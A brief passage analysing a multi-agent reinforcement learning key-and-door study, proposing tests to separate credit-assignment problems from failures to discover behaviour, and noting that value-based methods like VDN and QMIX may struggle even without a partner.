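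The three direct tests would narrow down the cause without identifying it. Dropping the key earns more when the partner uses dropped keys. A network that receives the door and key signals should be able to copy the right behaviour. Restarting training with agents that both know how to use the key would then show whether they keep dropping it. If they did, the problem would be that agents fail to discover the behaviour, and the researcher would still need an experiment like the one with the last action to find out why.

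Credit assignment may not explain every failure in the study either. In a version with one agent, one key and one door, a deep Q-network never settled above 50% success, even after an extensive search for better settings. Like that network, several of the nine algorithms, including VDN and QMIX, choose actions by their learned values, so some of their difficulty may be unrelated to having a partner.
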